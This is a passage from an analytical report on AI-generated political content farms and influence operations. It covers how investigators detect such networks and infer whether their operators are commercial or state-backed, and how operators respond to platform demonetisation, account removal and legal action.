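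Engagement can come from people who already agreed with a post's message, as with the angry comments about Sadiq Khan. The Chinese posts against data centres drew on existing worries about energy prices and local effects, and OpenAI did not think the posts had shifted public opinion.

Some propaganda may not be meant to persuade. ISD concluded that the pro-Iranian networks succeeded by amusing people with material such as LEGO-style videos mocking the United States and Israel. Someone can enjoy a joke about a president without changing their view of a war, although seeing hundreds of such jokes might gradually change it.

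A platform that is removing a network could measure some of these effects by hiding the posts from a random half of users a week earlier than from the rest, then surveying both groups about the network's main claims. A week would be too short to detect a slow change in political views, but should be long enough to show whether people had come to believe that Macron appeared in Epstein's emails.

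## How operations are detected and their motives inferred

An investigator who finds a suspicious political video has to work out whether AI made it, whether the account that posted it belongs to a network, and who runs that network and why. These questions need different evidence, so an investigator can be almost certain that AI made a video and still not know its purpose.

Steel, for example, documented a network of accounts that used influencers' stolen faces. In June 2026 Ashley Hetherington, an American content creator, posted a TikTok about dating as a Christian. In October an Instagram account called Raven posted a video in which Hetherington seemed to be discussing tariffs and Alberta's referendum. The researchers compared the two videos frame by frame. Her hair and eyes matched closely, with pixel correlations of 0.90 and 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for her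 mouth was 0.61, because AI had redrawn it. The researchers then found the other accounts through shared formats, captions and typing errors. The 293 accounts had posted 3,201 videos in three months and drawn 22.1 million plays.

The researchers learned much less about the operators. Posting dropped during nighttime hours in East and Southeast Asia, and some accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China. From this they concluded that the operators were almost certainly outside North America. They found no visible source of income, and the scripts were inconsistent. In one reel, a creator named Andrei Jikh seemed to say that Canada's economy was collapsing. In another, made from the same clip, he seemed to say that Canada was building a future beyond the United States. The operators may have been growing accounts to sell, or working for someone who wanted Canadians to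 quarrel. Steel reaches no conclusion about their purpose.

### Is the content AI-made?

Operators sometimes leave evidence of AI use in what they publish. On at least one of the 26 war news channels on YouTube, DFRLab found video descriptions that still contained a chatbot's suggestions for further edits. Such text is strong evidence that AI wrote the description, but operators can easily delete it. Finding the original footage, as the researchers did with Hetherington, provides evidence that is harder to dispute, but this works only when the operator started from a public video.

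Technology companies have tried to make detection less dependent on mistakes. C2PA, an industry standard, lets an AI tool attach a record of how a file was made. A watermark is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID, for example, hides statistical signals in the images, audio, video and text that the company's models produce, as Il Sole 24 Ore explains. Platforms can check uploaded files for both and label them for viewers. However, a screenshot doesn't keep the attached record, and some generators add neither a record nor a watermark.

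Indicator tested this system in October 2025 by publishing 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube had labelled everything made with OpenAI's models.

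*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined what ordinary users would find, rather than test posts. The researchers, working for the non-profit AI Forensics, searched TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland for 13 hashtags, including #trump, #health and #history, and examined the top 30 results. Two people judged each post independently, without seeing its labels or hashtags. They disagreed on about 10% of an initial sample and about 4% of later posts, and settled each disagreement by discussion. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, whereas Instagram had only 13 such posts.

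The table compares these audits with the stolen-face videos.

| Material | Date | Platform | Share with an AI label or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test posts | October 2025 | Five platforms combined | 33% |
| Test posts | March 2026 | LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each |
| Test posts | March 2026 | YouTube | About 50% |
| Test posts | March 2026 | TikTok | About 33% |
| Test posts | March 2026 | Instagram | 14% |
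| Search results | 16 June 2025 | TikTok | 42% |
| Search results | 26 June 2025 | TikTok | 59% |
| Search results | 18 June 2025 | Instagram | 23% |
| Stolen-face videos | August to November 2026 | TikTok | 4% |

TikTok did relatively well in the search audit mostly because creators disclosed their use of AI. TikTok itself had added only one of the official labels, and creators had added the rest. None of the stolen-face operators disclosed anything, so TikTok had to find their videos itself and missed nearly all of them. Those videos were probably also harder to detect because most of each frame was real. In the search audit, only 17% of TikTok videos that mixed real and AI-generated imagery had a label or disclosure, compared with 53% of fully synthetic ones.

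Stanusch and colleagues had no verified answers to check their judgements against, so nobody can calculate how accurate those judgements were. They counted a fake as real if it fooled both coders. Platforms probably missed many of those fakes too, in which case the true labelling rates would be lower than those in the table.

Viewers have few good tools for checking whether a picture is AI-generated. In August 2026, after new laws required AI companies to offer public detectors, Indicator found that seven providers did not appear to have one. Only one of the available detectors recognised every test image made with its own company's generator.

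The AI Forensics researchers also classified the accounts behind the posts, calling an account "agentic" if its latest ten posts consisted entirely of AI-generated imagery. Such accounts had posted 121 of the 140 different AI-generated videos in their TikTok sample, or 86%. For *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025), the organisation followed 354 agentic accounts for a month and counted more than 43,000 posts with 4.5 billion views, roughly 105,000 per post.

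A person who made ten pictures by hand would meet the definition of "agentic", although the name suggests software that runs itself. The definition also doesn't separate political accounts from others. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* reports that the material included sexualised images and fake medical advice as well as racist content. The definition helps investigators find likely content farms, but they then have to look at what each one is doing.

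It would also have missed Caleb Chan's ghost creators, who were real people reading scripts. Tani reports that Riddance AI, the company that helped expose them, thought the network used actors partly to avoid YouTube's AI labels.

### Are the accounts connected?

Investigators connect accounts by looking for features that independent operators are unlikely to share. Ten of the ghost-creator channels used the same piece of music, which also appeared on Chan's geopolitics channel. Seven repeated the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold". A page of links for one presenter, "William", led to another presenter's channel, and a video of "Omar" appeared on a channel that supposedly belonged to "Julian".

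The misplaced video is the best of these clues, because someone needed access to Julian's channel to put it there. Different operators can take the same music from a shared library. A repeated phrase may only mean that two operators used the same language model, since models tend to repeat certain phrases. Hundreds of unrelated beginners can also use the same template or tutorial and produce accounts that look like one network.

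Accounts that post the same thing within minutes of each other can also look like a covert political campaign when their motive is commercial. Chan described synchronised posting as a growth trick, writing on X that if 26 accounts posted the same hashtag within ten minutes, the algorithm treated it as breaking news. He said he had tested this nine times. Nobody has verified his claim, but it gives any commercial operator who believes it a reason to coordinate.

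Platforms have better evidence than outsiders because they can see internet addresses, login patterns and devices, so they may know that one phone controls 40 accounts with different names and faces. Even this evidence has limits, because a marketing firm may run accounts for several clients from the same office.

### "Pundit by Prompt"

Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, could not determine whether a large group of AI commentators had a common owner. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026) describes more than 300 accounts and channels on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and smaller platforms. The commentators posed as experts on economic, social and political subjects, mostly in English and Spanish.

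More than 150 of these accounts and channels used the same group of invented presenters, who discussed world affairs, technology, finance, and gold and silver. One appeared on 154 channels, so often that social media users made a meme about the character. More than 140 other YouTube channels showed deepfakes of real people, including retired US Army colonel Douglas Macgregor, educator and commentator Jiang Xueqin, and American television presenter Rachel Maddow.

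Because the same personas kept discussing similar topics in similar templates, Sadek and Turner thought the operators probably shared a production system and promotion strategy. But they could not confirm that the accounts formed one network, identify any operator or find out where the invented faces came from. One owner could have run all 154 channels, or dozens of people could have bought the same avatar or copied a presenter who seemed successful.

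The politics were also ambiguous. Much of the commentary was factual and unbiased, but criticism of the West and praise for China recurred, often in videos about Iran, Ukraine or the South China Sea. This could suggest a government sponsor, but there are also commercial explanations. Macgregor is a well-known critic of American foreign policy, so a convincing copy of him has to criticize it too. People who watch videos about buying gold may also like to hear that the dollar and the West are in decline.

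Several details suggest that at least some of the operators wanted money. The videos were repetitive, and many covered investments. Some channels had deleted their old videos and started again with a different subject or persona. Most channels dated from 2026, but others went back to 2007. People who buy old channels and follow demand would be expected to produce this pattern, though a state's contractor could do the same. Sadek and Turner say only that monetisation may be a motive behind some of the accounts, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

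Most of the YouTube videos had an AI label, but viewers still addressed comments and questions to the presenters. The researchers saw no AI labels on the other platforms. Invented experts have also spread beyond English and Spanish. Euronews' *AI-generated 'experts' front German-language political video network* (2026) covers 47 YouTube channels whose artificial presenters discussed wars and German politics, with more than 7.5 million views.

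### The 304 pro-Trump avatars

The New York Times began tracking AI-generated Trump supporters on TikTok in January 2026 and eventually found at least 304 accounts. Its article, also published in The Star as *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, describes a blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court who all say, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." Their captions were identical and ungrammatical. Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views.

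Many of the accounts were clearly linked. They shared faces, profile pictures and sound effects, some followed one another, and at least 13 had the same garbled biography. The operators were also experimenting. One account changed its avatar's appearance six times over 37 videos. Another avatar, whose posts Trump shared, had a heavy foreign accent on her first day and an American one the next.

Experts told the newspaper that the accounts could belong to a hired content farm, a foreign influence operation or an experiment. But TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts and said it had found "zero indication of covert influence operations." It called the operators spammers who wanted engagement.

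TikTok may well be right, but the article reports the company's conclusion without the evidence. Good evidence would include phones also used to run accounts about pets or celebrities, attempts to join Creator Rewards, or messages offering accounts for sale. Outsiders could check whether accounts switched to longer videos after reaching 10,000 followers, as some of Maldita's protest accounts did, which would suggest that they were businesses.

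TikTok would find it harder to rule out a political client. If a campaign paid a marketing firm by bank transfer, TikTok would see only a firm running a lot of spammy accounts. Zuhair Lakhani, co-founder of Doublespeed, a company that sells AI influencers to advertisers, said Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had all approached his company. He said it turned them down but that many others accepted such work. He estimated that each avatar post cost $1 to $3 to make, so a thousand would cost at most $3,000. The Republican National Committee said it had nothing to do with the accounts.

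Neither the newspaper nor the researchers it consulted found a similar left-leaning network. This fits the commercial explanation if Trump supporters are the more profitable audience, but it also fits the explanation that a client wanted to help Republicans.

### Can behaviour give an account away?

Researchers have tried to detect suspicious accounts from their writing alone. Uehara and Murayama (2026), in *Impression Zombies*, studied accounts on X that post irrelevant replies under popular posts, apparently to collect views and qualify for payment. In July 2024 they gathered 9,909 replies to 101 Japanese posts that had each received more than 50,000 likes within a day. Four people flagged replies that were irrelevant to the original post and sounded mechanical. Replies flagged by at least two of the four were classed as zombie replies, which gave 4,360 zombie replies and 5,549 ordinary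 ones. Agreement between the labellers was good, at 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The researchers' software turns the original post and the reply into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, then learns which combinations are typical of zombies. They first trained it on 250,000 ordinary exchanges from early 2020, before X paid anyone for views. They set aside a fifth of the labelled data for testing, and the software classified 92% of it correctly. It caught 88% of the zombie replies, and 93% of the replies it flagged were labelled as zombies.

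The software's flags would be much less reliable where zombies are rare. Zombies wrote 44% of the replies in this sample. If they wrote only 1% of 10,000 replies elsewhere, the software would catch 88 of their 100 replies. It would also wrongly flag about 495 ordinary replies, based on its error rate of about 5% on ordinary replies in the test. Only about 15% of the flagged replies would then be from zombies.

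The test was also fairly easy. The researchers split the replies at random, so replies to the same 101 posts probably appeared in both the training and the test data. The software made predictable mistakes, flagging short but sensible replies and missing zombie accounts that copied the original post word for word. An operator who used a chatbot to write relevant replies might avoid detection.

Posting frequency may be a more durable clue. In a separate comparison of 5,497 accounts, zombies averaged about 43 posts a day and other users 14. Among accounts less than 500 days old, the averages were 87 and 14. Phrases such as "follow back" were also typical of zombies' profiles, but that finding is partly circular because the researchers had treated a profile not written in Japanese as a sign of a zombie.

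Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, proposes almost the opposite clue, that AI personas may be too consistent. He gave eight political personas, such as a sarcastic far-right man or an empathetic moderate, to four language models small enough to run on a good home computer. Each model wrote two replies per persona for 180 discussions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, one to the original post and one to a counter-argument. The models never refused to write any of the 11,520 replies.

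Another copy of one of the four models then scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how well its style, tone and stance matched the persona. Average scores were typically between 4.1 and 4.3. The personas also became more ideological when someone disagreed with them. For the far-left and far-right personas, the share of replies that counted as extreme rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%. Ideological scores varied little between topics, with a typical spread of about 6% of the average.

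Olejnik suggests that investigators look for accounts whose opinions and manner hardly change between conversations. The idea is reasonable, but he did not build or test a detector. He also had no human replies for comparison, and a committed activist may be just as repetitive. The study used a fresh prompt for each reply, so it doesn't show how a persona would behave over months. In practice, operators often make their personas inconsistent, as with the avatar that changed appearance six times and the YouTube presenter Felmon, who went from attacking Trump to attacking Democrats.

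### X's country label

In November 2025, X began showing users where accounts were based. Its "About this account" panel also lists how often an account has changed its username and which country's app store it uses, according to Indicator. Users immediately found that many patriotic American accounts seemed to be based abroad. Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025), which carries NPR's reporting, mentions "@American", based in Pakistan, and "@MAGANationX", based in Eastern Europe. An Ivanka Trump fan account with nearly a million followers was based in Nigeria. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* adds that several accounts supposedly belonging to Trump-supporting women were based in Thailand.

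The panel also contained errors. Three NBC journalists found that X placed them in countries they had recently visited, and Fortune (2025) noted that X placed the American author Hank Green in Japan. People accused a man in Gaza of being an impostor because X connected his account to a British app store. He posted a video of himself among tents and said he had once studied in London. Social Media Today reports that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed some errors on an old process for estimating location. X soon removed the information about where accounts were created.

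Bier said an update would make the tool 99.99% accurate, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that nobody could independently verify this. Even at that rate, the tool would mislabel 50,000 accounts out of 500 million. The errors would fall mainly on groups such as travellers and people who use virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Some operators also have a financial reason to mislead such a system, as did the TikTok users in the Maldita.es investigation who disguised where they lived.

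Even a correct location is weak evidence of motive. DiResta told NPR that the foreign operators mostly wanted money, and Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher, agreed that in all probability most were "just people engaging in capitalism". Fortune reported no evidence of links between the newly exposed accounts and foreign states. Some of the accounts had never claimed to be American. Doge Designer, for example, is based in India and praises Elon Musk to 1.7 million followers.

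Location is more useful when investigators already have other evidence. Linvill's team had long suspected that Iran controlled some accounts that posed as British citizens and posted about Scottish independence. When Linvill looked one up, X's panel listed it as having connected through an Iranian Android app. This would be weak evidence about a random account, but here it matched a suspicion the researchers already had for other reasons.

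### How much should a clue change an investigator's mind?

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh such evidence. In terms of odds, it is:

new odds = old odds × P(clue if commercial) / P(clue if state-driven)

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that of every 20 networks like the one under investigation, 19 are commercial and one is state-driven, so the odds start at 19 to 1 in favour of a commercial operator. The investigator then notices that every post supports the same side. Suppose 60% of commercial networks and 90% of state-driven ones post like this:

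19 × 0.60 / 0.90 ≈ 12.7

The odds that the network is commercial are now about 12.7 to 1, so the probability has fallen from 95% to about 93%. One-sided posting is more common among state-driven networks in this example, but there are so many more commercial networks that the investigator should barely change their mind.

The conclusion depends heavily on the starting odds. If an intelligence agency had already given good reason to suspect the network, the odds might start at 1 to 1, and the same clue would raise the chance that a state was behind it to 60%. Investigators who start with different assumptions can therefore disagree about the same posts.

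Sloppy work is similarly weak evidence. The misspellings in the Sri Lankan network came from a business, but the Russian operators of DCWeekly were also careless, publishing articles with chatbot notes still attached. If both kinds of operator make such mistakes about equally often, the fraction in the formula is close to one and the odds hardly change. Counting clumsy English and a foreign location as separate clues would also be wrong, because people abroad are more likely to write clumsy English.

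Investigators can learn more from where a farm gets its material. Graphika's *Falsos Amigos* describes 11 websites and 16 social media accounts that used AI to translate and summarise articles, all from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. A farm looking for free copy might take some articles from CGTN, as "Malaysia Pulse" took some from Xinhua, but it would have little commercial reason to use only CGTN. Links to a known operation are also good evidence of motive. Graphika's *The #Americans*, published just before the 2026 midterms, connected three groups of fake American voters to the Chinese operation Spamouflage.

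Events occasionally make it possible to test claims about who runs an operation. After strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, a claim went viral that Russian bots supporting MAGA, Reform UK and Germany's far-right AfD had gone silent. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity. This counts against the claim, though Russian operators who used computers elsewhere would also have stayed active.

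### Payment records and internal documents

Investigators usually need to trace money or instructions to learn who wanted the posts. Website registration and hosting records can show who pays for a site, but many owners use privacy services to conceal their identities, and hosting companies don't normally share customer details. Platforms have records of where they send creators' earnings. Banks may have more information, but journalists can't get it simply by asking.

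Semafor's investigation of the ghost creators shows how useful such records can be. People close to Governor Newsom had privately suspected a foreign power, and Riddance AI's researchers had wondered about a political group. Then an actor who played one of the presenters told Tani that he was a paid spokesperson hired through a broker. He named the broker as "Casgains", the name of one of Chan's businesses. Together with the casting advertisements and the internal dashboard, this pointed to Chan, a young American entrepreneur. It did not establish whether anyone was paying him, and nobody has published evidence that he had political clients.

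Internal documents, such as the Russian and Iranian progress reports that OpenAI found, can be even more revealing, though investigators still have to check that they are genuine.

In the earlier example, finding government instructions would change the odds much more than finding none. Suppose investigators would find credible instructions in 5% of state-driven cases and in only 0.01% of commercial ones, where they would have to be forged or misunderstood. Finding them would change the odds from 12.7 to 1 for a commercial operator to about 39 to 1 for a state. Finding none would raise the odds for a commercial operator only to about 13.3 to 1, because in most state-driven cases there would be nothing to find. A statement such as TikTok's "zero indication" is therefore strong evidence only if TikTok would probably have found an indication had there been one.

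### What platforms no longer share

Researchers once had more opportunity to check platforms' conclusions. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalls that platforms often gave outside researchers data on the influence operations they removed. From 2019 to 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory, where she worked, published more than 70 analyses of these operations. Platforms could see logins and devices, while the researchers could follow an operation across several platforms. The researchers' evidence sometimes supported a platform's attribution and sometimes did not.

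Researchers could also check whether anyone had paid attention. In October 2022 Twitter shared data on six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that had targeted the American midterms. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets, 84% of which received no likes.

Musk bought Twitter the day after it released the data. Republican politicians and other critics soon began to describe contact between platforms, researchers and government as censorship. By early 2024, X had largely stopped exchanging information with other companies about influence networks. The Stanford Internet Observatory later closed, which DiResta attributes to political pressure. She has a personal stake in this dispute, but companies now clearly publish less data.

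Outside researchers can add to what platforms find. *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*, one of the Stanford Internet Observatory's last studies, checked 90 X accounts that Meta had identified as part of foreign operations and found five still active in April 2024. It also found 21 more accounts that appeared to belong to the Chinese network, ten of them still active.

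In 2026 X announced that it had identified roughly 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted on American AI and energy policy. It did not explain what the rest had done or how many people had seen any of the posts. DiResta complained that politicians were already blaming all 200,000 for opposition to data centres. Linvill reconstructed part of the network from other sources and found that it had essentially no audience.

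Researchers have to find workarounds when they lack data from platforms. Stanusch and colleagues had an automated Android phone open each post in the Instagram app to check for AI labels, because the data they could download didn't include the labels. This method works for a few hundred posts, but it can't show which accounts share a phone or a bank account.

A platform could let outsiders check its conclusions without publishing anyone's private information. TikTok, for instance, could show a few researchers in confidence how many devices ran the 304 avatar accounts, what else those devices posted, and whether any of the accounts had applied for payment. If the same devices also ran accounts about babies and tarot, TikTok's description of the operators as spammers would be much more credible. The researchers still could not tell whether a client had paid the operators outside TikTok.

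## How operators respond to demonetisation, removal and law

A platform can act against a content farm by cutting its pay, showing its posts to fewer people or removing its accounts. Facebook has separate rules for each, so a post can stay online and spread widely without earning anything (Cinque, 2026, *Why Meta is paying for controversial content*). The profit formula suggests that operators' responses will depend on both the measure and who pays them.

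### What the formula predicts

In the formula, demonetisation reduces r, the pay per thousand qualified views, to zero but does not change S, the outside income. Showing posts to fewer people reduces V, the number of views. Removal raises d, the monthly chance of losing the account, and making new accounts harder to get raises K, the cost of replacing a lost one.

The illustrative TikTok account earned $322 a month and cost $80 to run. If it permanently lost its pay, the operator would have to stop, find outside income or move to another platform. After a temporary suspension, the operator could wait. The table shows a year's profit for this account if the operator keeps posting throughout.

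| Time without pay | Profit for the year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,904 | |
| Two days | $2,883 | −1% |
| One month | $2,582 | −11% |
| Three months | $1,938 | −33% |
| Nine months | $6 | −100% |
| The whole year | −$960 | |

Removal can cost the operator little. After paying for posts, the operator makes $262 a month from the account, before any replacement costs. If the platform removes the account at the end of a month and a new one costs $100, the operator still makes $162 that month. If a replacement costs $1,000, the operator loses money on average once the chance of removal passes about 26% a month.

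Platforms can therefore make removal more effective by making it harder or more expensive for operators to start again. They can raise entry thresholds, check identities and keep unpaid earnings. If the illustrative account were removed with two months' earnings unpaid, its operator would lose $644, far more than the $100 a new account costs. YouTube can delay payment for up to 90 days while it investigates a violation, and can keep earnings it has not yet paid.

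A state-driven operation also has a sponsor's budget. If the sponsor provided a hypothetical $5,000 a month, losing $322 in platform pay would cut the operation's income by only 6%. Its staff would have to rebuild after a removal, but could do so for as long as the sponsor kept paying. Lower reach should matter more to a sponsor who wants an audience than to one who mainly reads reports.

If this is right, lasting demonetisation should hurt farms that depend on platform payments, hurt farms with their own shops or websites less, and hardly affect state-driven operations. Both profit-driven and state-driven operators should return after removals wherever new accounts are cheap.

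### Facebook pages that got their pay back

The most detailed evidence on demonetisation comes from Bosnia and Herzegovina. What to Fix worked with Raskrinkavanje, a Bosnian fact-checking group that rates posts for Meta, on *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026). The paper covers 290 Facebook pages that Raskrinkavanje had fact-checked at least ten times between 2020 and 2025. It compares the dates of the ratings with an archive of Meta's lists of paid partners, which shows when each page had access to a pay programme.

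Fifty-one of the pages (18%) had been in at least one programme, and a third of those had joined more than one. Meta also invited nine repeat offenders to its newer Content Monetization programme. One was the page Raskrinkavanje had checked most often, with 464 fact-checks, 424 of them uncorrected.

Meta cut off some pages, but the number of false ratings did not consistently predict which ones. Some pages received as many as 30 false ratings during a single contract. In several cases, Meta seems to have blocked a page from one programme, such as advertising on Reels, while leaving it in others.

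Meta later let 84% of the accounts it had demonetised earn money again. More than half of the restrictions ended within a month, and some lasted only two days. Several accounts could earn again even though Raskrinkavanje had not lifted its ratings. Penalties this short would give an operator little reason to change anything, judging by the illustrative account.

These results come from one fact-checker in one country, and Meta may be stricter elsewhere. Meta may also have cancelled some ratings under its own expiry rules, in which case some reinstatements that look unjustified followed its policy. The 84% is based on at most 51 pages, the only ones with any pay to lose. Access to a programme doesn't show how much a page earned, and the researchers chose pages for their fact-checks, not for their use of AI or their motives. Meta had not answered the organisation's questions by publication.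 It also gave Euronews no immediate reply, according to Desmarais, in *Banned but still paid*.

The other 239 pages had no recorded history in Meta's pay programmes, yet each had posted enough dubious material to attract at least ten fact-checks. Some may have earned money from advertising on their own websites, and others may have had political aims. Demonetisation could not have stopped them, because they had no pay from Meta to lose.

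Timing weakens the penalty further. Docot observes that on Facebook the truth comes out only after the money has been earned. A hoax can get most of its views within days, so a page that is demonetised a month later may already have been paid for it. In the United States, where Meta no longer works with fact-checkers, even this late penalty is in doubt. What to Fix notes that, according to Meta, the community notes that replaced fact-checks carry no penalties.

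### X's rule on war videos

X announced its rule on AI-generated war videos on 3 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran. Users lose 90 days' pay for a first offence, but their videos can stay up. 404 Media (2026) reported that Nikita Bier of X said the company would find offenders through Community Notes and through metadata or other signals left by AI tools.

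The next day Bier described a man in Pakistan who was running 31 hacked accounts that posted AI war videos. Their usernames had all been changed on 27 February to "Iran War Monitor" or something similar, according to The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* (2026). A 90-day suspension of one account will not do much harm to someone who can steal so many. In the formula, K is close to zero for this operator, though X's identity checks should make it harder to get paid through a stolen account.

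The rule was also narrow. Bier did not mention AI-generated photographs in the announcement or say whether X would reduce the reach of fake footage, according to The Times of Israel's *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant*. Gizmodo described a video game clip, captioned as an Iranian plane attacking an American ship, that had drawn over seven million views. A rule about AI did not obviously cover it. An operator who lost money on AI videos could switch to game footage or old clips at almost no cost.

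Early results were poor. Joe Bodnar of ISD told the news agency AFP that his feeds were "still flooded" with AI-generated war content and that creators didn't seem to have been deterred. According to Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*, he pointed to an AI clip of an Iranian strike on Israel, posted by an account that was eligible for payment. The clip had more views than Bier's message about the crackdown. X did not respond when AFP asked how many accounts it had demonetised.

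Many people who post such fakes were never in the pay programme. Community Notes can still correct their posts, but a study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that X leaves more than 90% of proposed notes unpublished, according to Daily Sabah's *AI fakes of Middle East war flood X feeds despite new policy*. This is also a problem for the pay rule, because Community Notes are one of its two triggers.

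The rule may still have had an effect. Bodnar was describing his own feeds soon after the announcement, and there might have been more fakes without the rule. A proper test would compare paid and unpaid accounts before and after 3 March. If the rule worked, unlabelled AI war videos should have fallen more among paid accounts than among unpaid ones.

X kept the rule when Original Content Rewards replaced the earlier programme in September 2026. It did not let accounts with suspended pay join the new programme at launch, so a 90-day penalty imposed that summer could have lasted longer than 90 days.

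### Crackdowns on copied and mass-produced content

Pavithran's *New rules revealed* reports that X replaced its old programme because the incentives had become "misaligned", according to its head of creators, Allegra Jacchia. Some creators were reusing other people's work to earn payouts. In July, Bier said X had found 1.5 million stolen posts in its latest cycle and would redirect more than $1 million to the people who had made them, according to a Ukrainian-language report, *X розправляється з творцями, що крадуть контент* (Сизов, 2026). That averages about 67 cents per stolen post, which copiers could have earned for a few seconds' work.

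Redirecting the money from copies to the original author removes the reward for copying. But an operator who can no longer earn from copies can ask a chatbot for a new version, and software that looks for duplicates will probably miss a newly generated picture or paragraph. Stricter rules against copying may therefore push farms towards generated content, unless the platform also refuses to pay for that.

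Meta's rules have a similar gap. Facebook counts content as original if the page's owner filmed or "produced" it, and the rules do not mention AI, so the operator of an invented soldier could argue that their content qualifies. Meta does act against impersonation. It removed more than 20 million accounts that impersonated large creators in 2025, and reports of such impersonation fell by 33%, according to Tubefilter's *Facebook says it wants to promote original content*. The fall in reports is better evidence of success than the number of removals, which can rise simply because operators keep opening new accounts to replace the ones removed.

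In January 2026, YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views as part of a campaign against AI slop (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). The channels averaged about 2.2 million subscribers each. Removal hurts large channels most, because an operator might get a new channel to YouTube's payment threshold of 1,000 subscribers within weeks, but winning back two million could take years. But enforcement was uneven, and 23 of the 26 war news channels that DFRLab studied were still active.

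YouTube tries to punish owners as well as their channels. Someone who loses one channel, or its right to earn, may not use another to get round the penalty, and YouTube can terminate all their channels if they try. What to Fix recommends that Meta similarly apply a restriction to every account and payment method an offender controls. It also wants minimum suspension periods and a fresh application, reviewed by a person, before an offender can earn again. These changes would move most suspensions from the second or third row of the table towards the bottom.

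In December 2026 YouTube went further and stopped paying for AI-generated music, saying it wanted to connect fans with "high-quality music made by humans" (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*). This rule depends on how the music was made, whereas the July rules were mostly about repetitive or manipulative content. People who ran AI music channels for money now have a reason to try other subjects, and some may turn to politics, as other operators have.

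### The price of fake engagement

Removal should deter operators more where replacements are expensive. The latest test by NATO StratCom COE includes some prices. Between September and November 2025, its researchers published 126 posts from 28 fake accounts on seven platforms and bought followers, likes, comments, shares and views for them. They identified 30,011 accounts that supplied this engagement, then checked how much of the engagement the platforms removed.

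Ten euros bought 156,000 views on X. A newly created fake account cost less than one euro cent on Instagram, about nine cents on Facebook, and around 72 cents on VKontakte, a Russian social network, which was the most expensive. These accounts had no real audience, so they would not replace a farm's page with 50,000 followers. But for at most about €72, an operator could replace a hundred bots that boosted such a page.

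| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Bought engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

In the study, the platforms removed an average of 50% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. Sellers also completed only 77% of orders within 72 hours, compared with 96% the year before, which the centre takes as a sign of better defences. The study gives two different figures for the engagement left on TikTok.

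Removing an account doesn't necessarily remove the engagement it produced. VKontakte removed nearly all the bots, but most of their likes and comments stayed. A post can keep looking popular after the bots are gone, so the buyer may not need to replace them.

The market has survived the removals. Researchers estimated from cryptocurrency records that one Russia-based seller took in about $265,000 between November 2023 and November 2025, or roughly $11,000 a month. Most of the other material the bots promoted was commercial, especially cryptocurrency scams, but political material has increased every year. Bots on X reposted criticism of the Democrats, while bots on Bluesky followed accounts that criticised Trump. On several platforms, bots promoted content praising China's military. Action against one such seller could therefore raise costs for both profit-driven and political customers.

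The researchers also used fake advertising accounts to buy 206,234 views for €130. An operator who has lost an audience can start buying a new one at that price, provided the platform accepts the adverts.

### How state campaigns return

Governments have used stronger measures against state-driven operations than any platform can, including sanctions, criminal charges and website seizures, but several operations have survived. US prosecutors charged Yevgeny Prigozhin and the Internet Research Agency in February 2018. Prigozhin died in 2023, but in September and October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI reported activity they linked to Politology, the reported successor to his influence operations.

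Spamouflage has also persisted. In April 2023 the US Justice Department charged 34 Chinese police officers over a network of fake accounts that researchers associate with it. A year later OpenAI banned accounts belonging to the operation, and Graphika then connected it to accounts posing as American voters. Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitates the websites of real newspapers, continued after the European Union sanctioned two Russian companies behind it in July 2023. More than a year later, American authorities seized 32 web domains it was using.

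Being exposed did not stop Storm-1516 either. Its operators were still inventing stories for the elections in Hungary and Armenia in 2026, more than two years after researchers exposed DCWeekly, the site behind the yacht story.

All this is what one would expect if a sponsor's money matters more than losing accounts. But the well-known operations are a biased sample, because one that gave up after its first removal would not have become known for persistence. The measures may also have made the survivors slower or more expensive to run. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an Iranian network that used fake political scientists and a second group of accounts to spread their posts. The network began targeting English speakers in the summer of 2025, and Meta removed it later that year, before it had built a real audience, so its operators will have to start over if they return.

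Some operators now depend less on accounts that a platform can remove. Storm-1516 has paid influencers to post its stories, and the Iranian operators whom OpenAI exposed placed articles with real news outlets. Removing a fake journalist's social media profile does not remove the journalist's articles. Operators may have chosen these methods to reach more people, but the methods also make enforcement harder.

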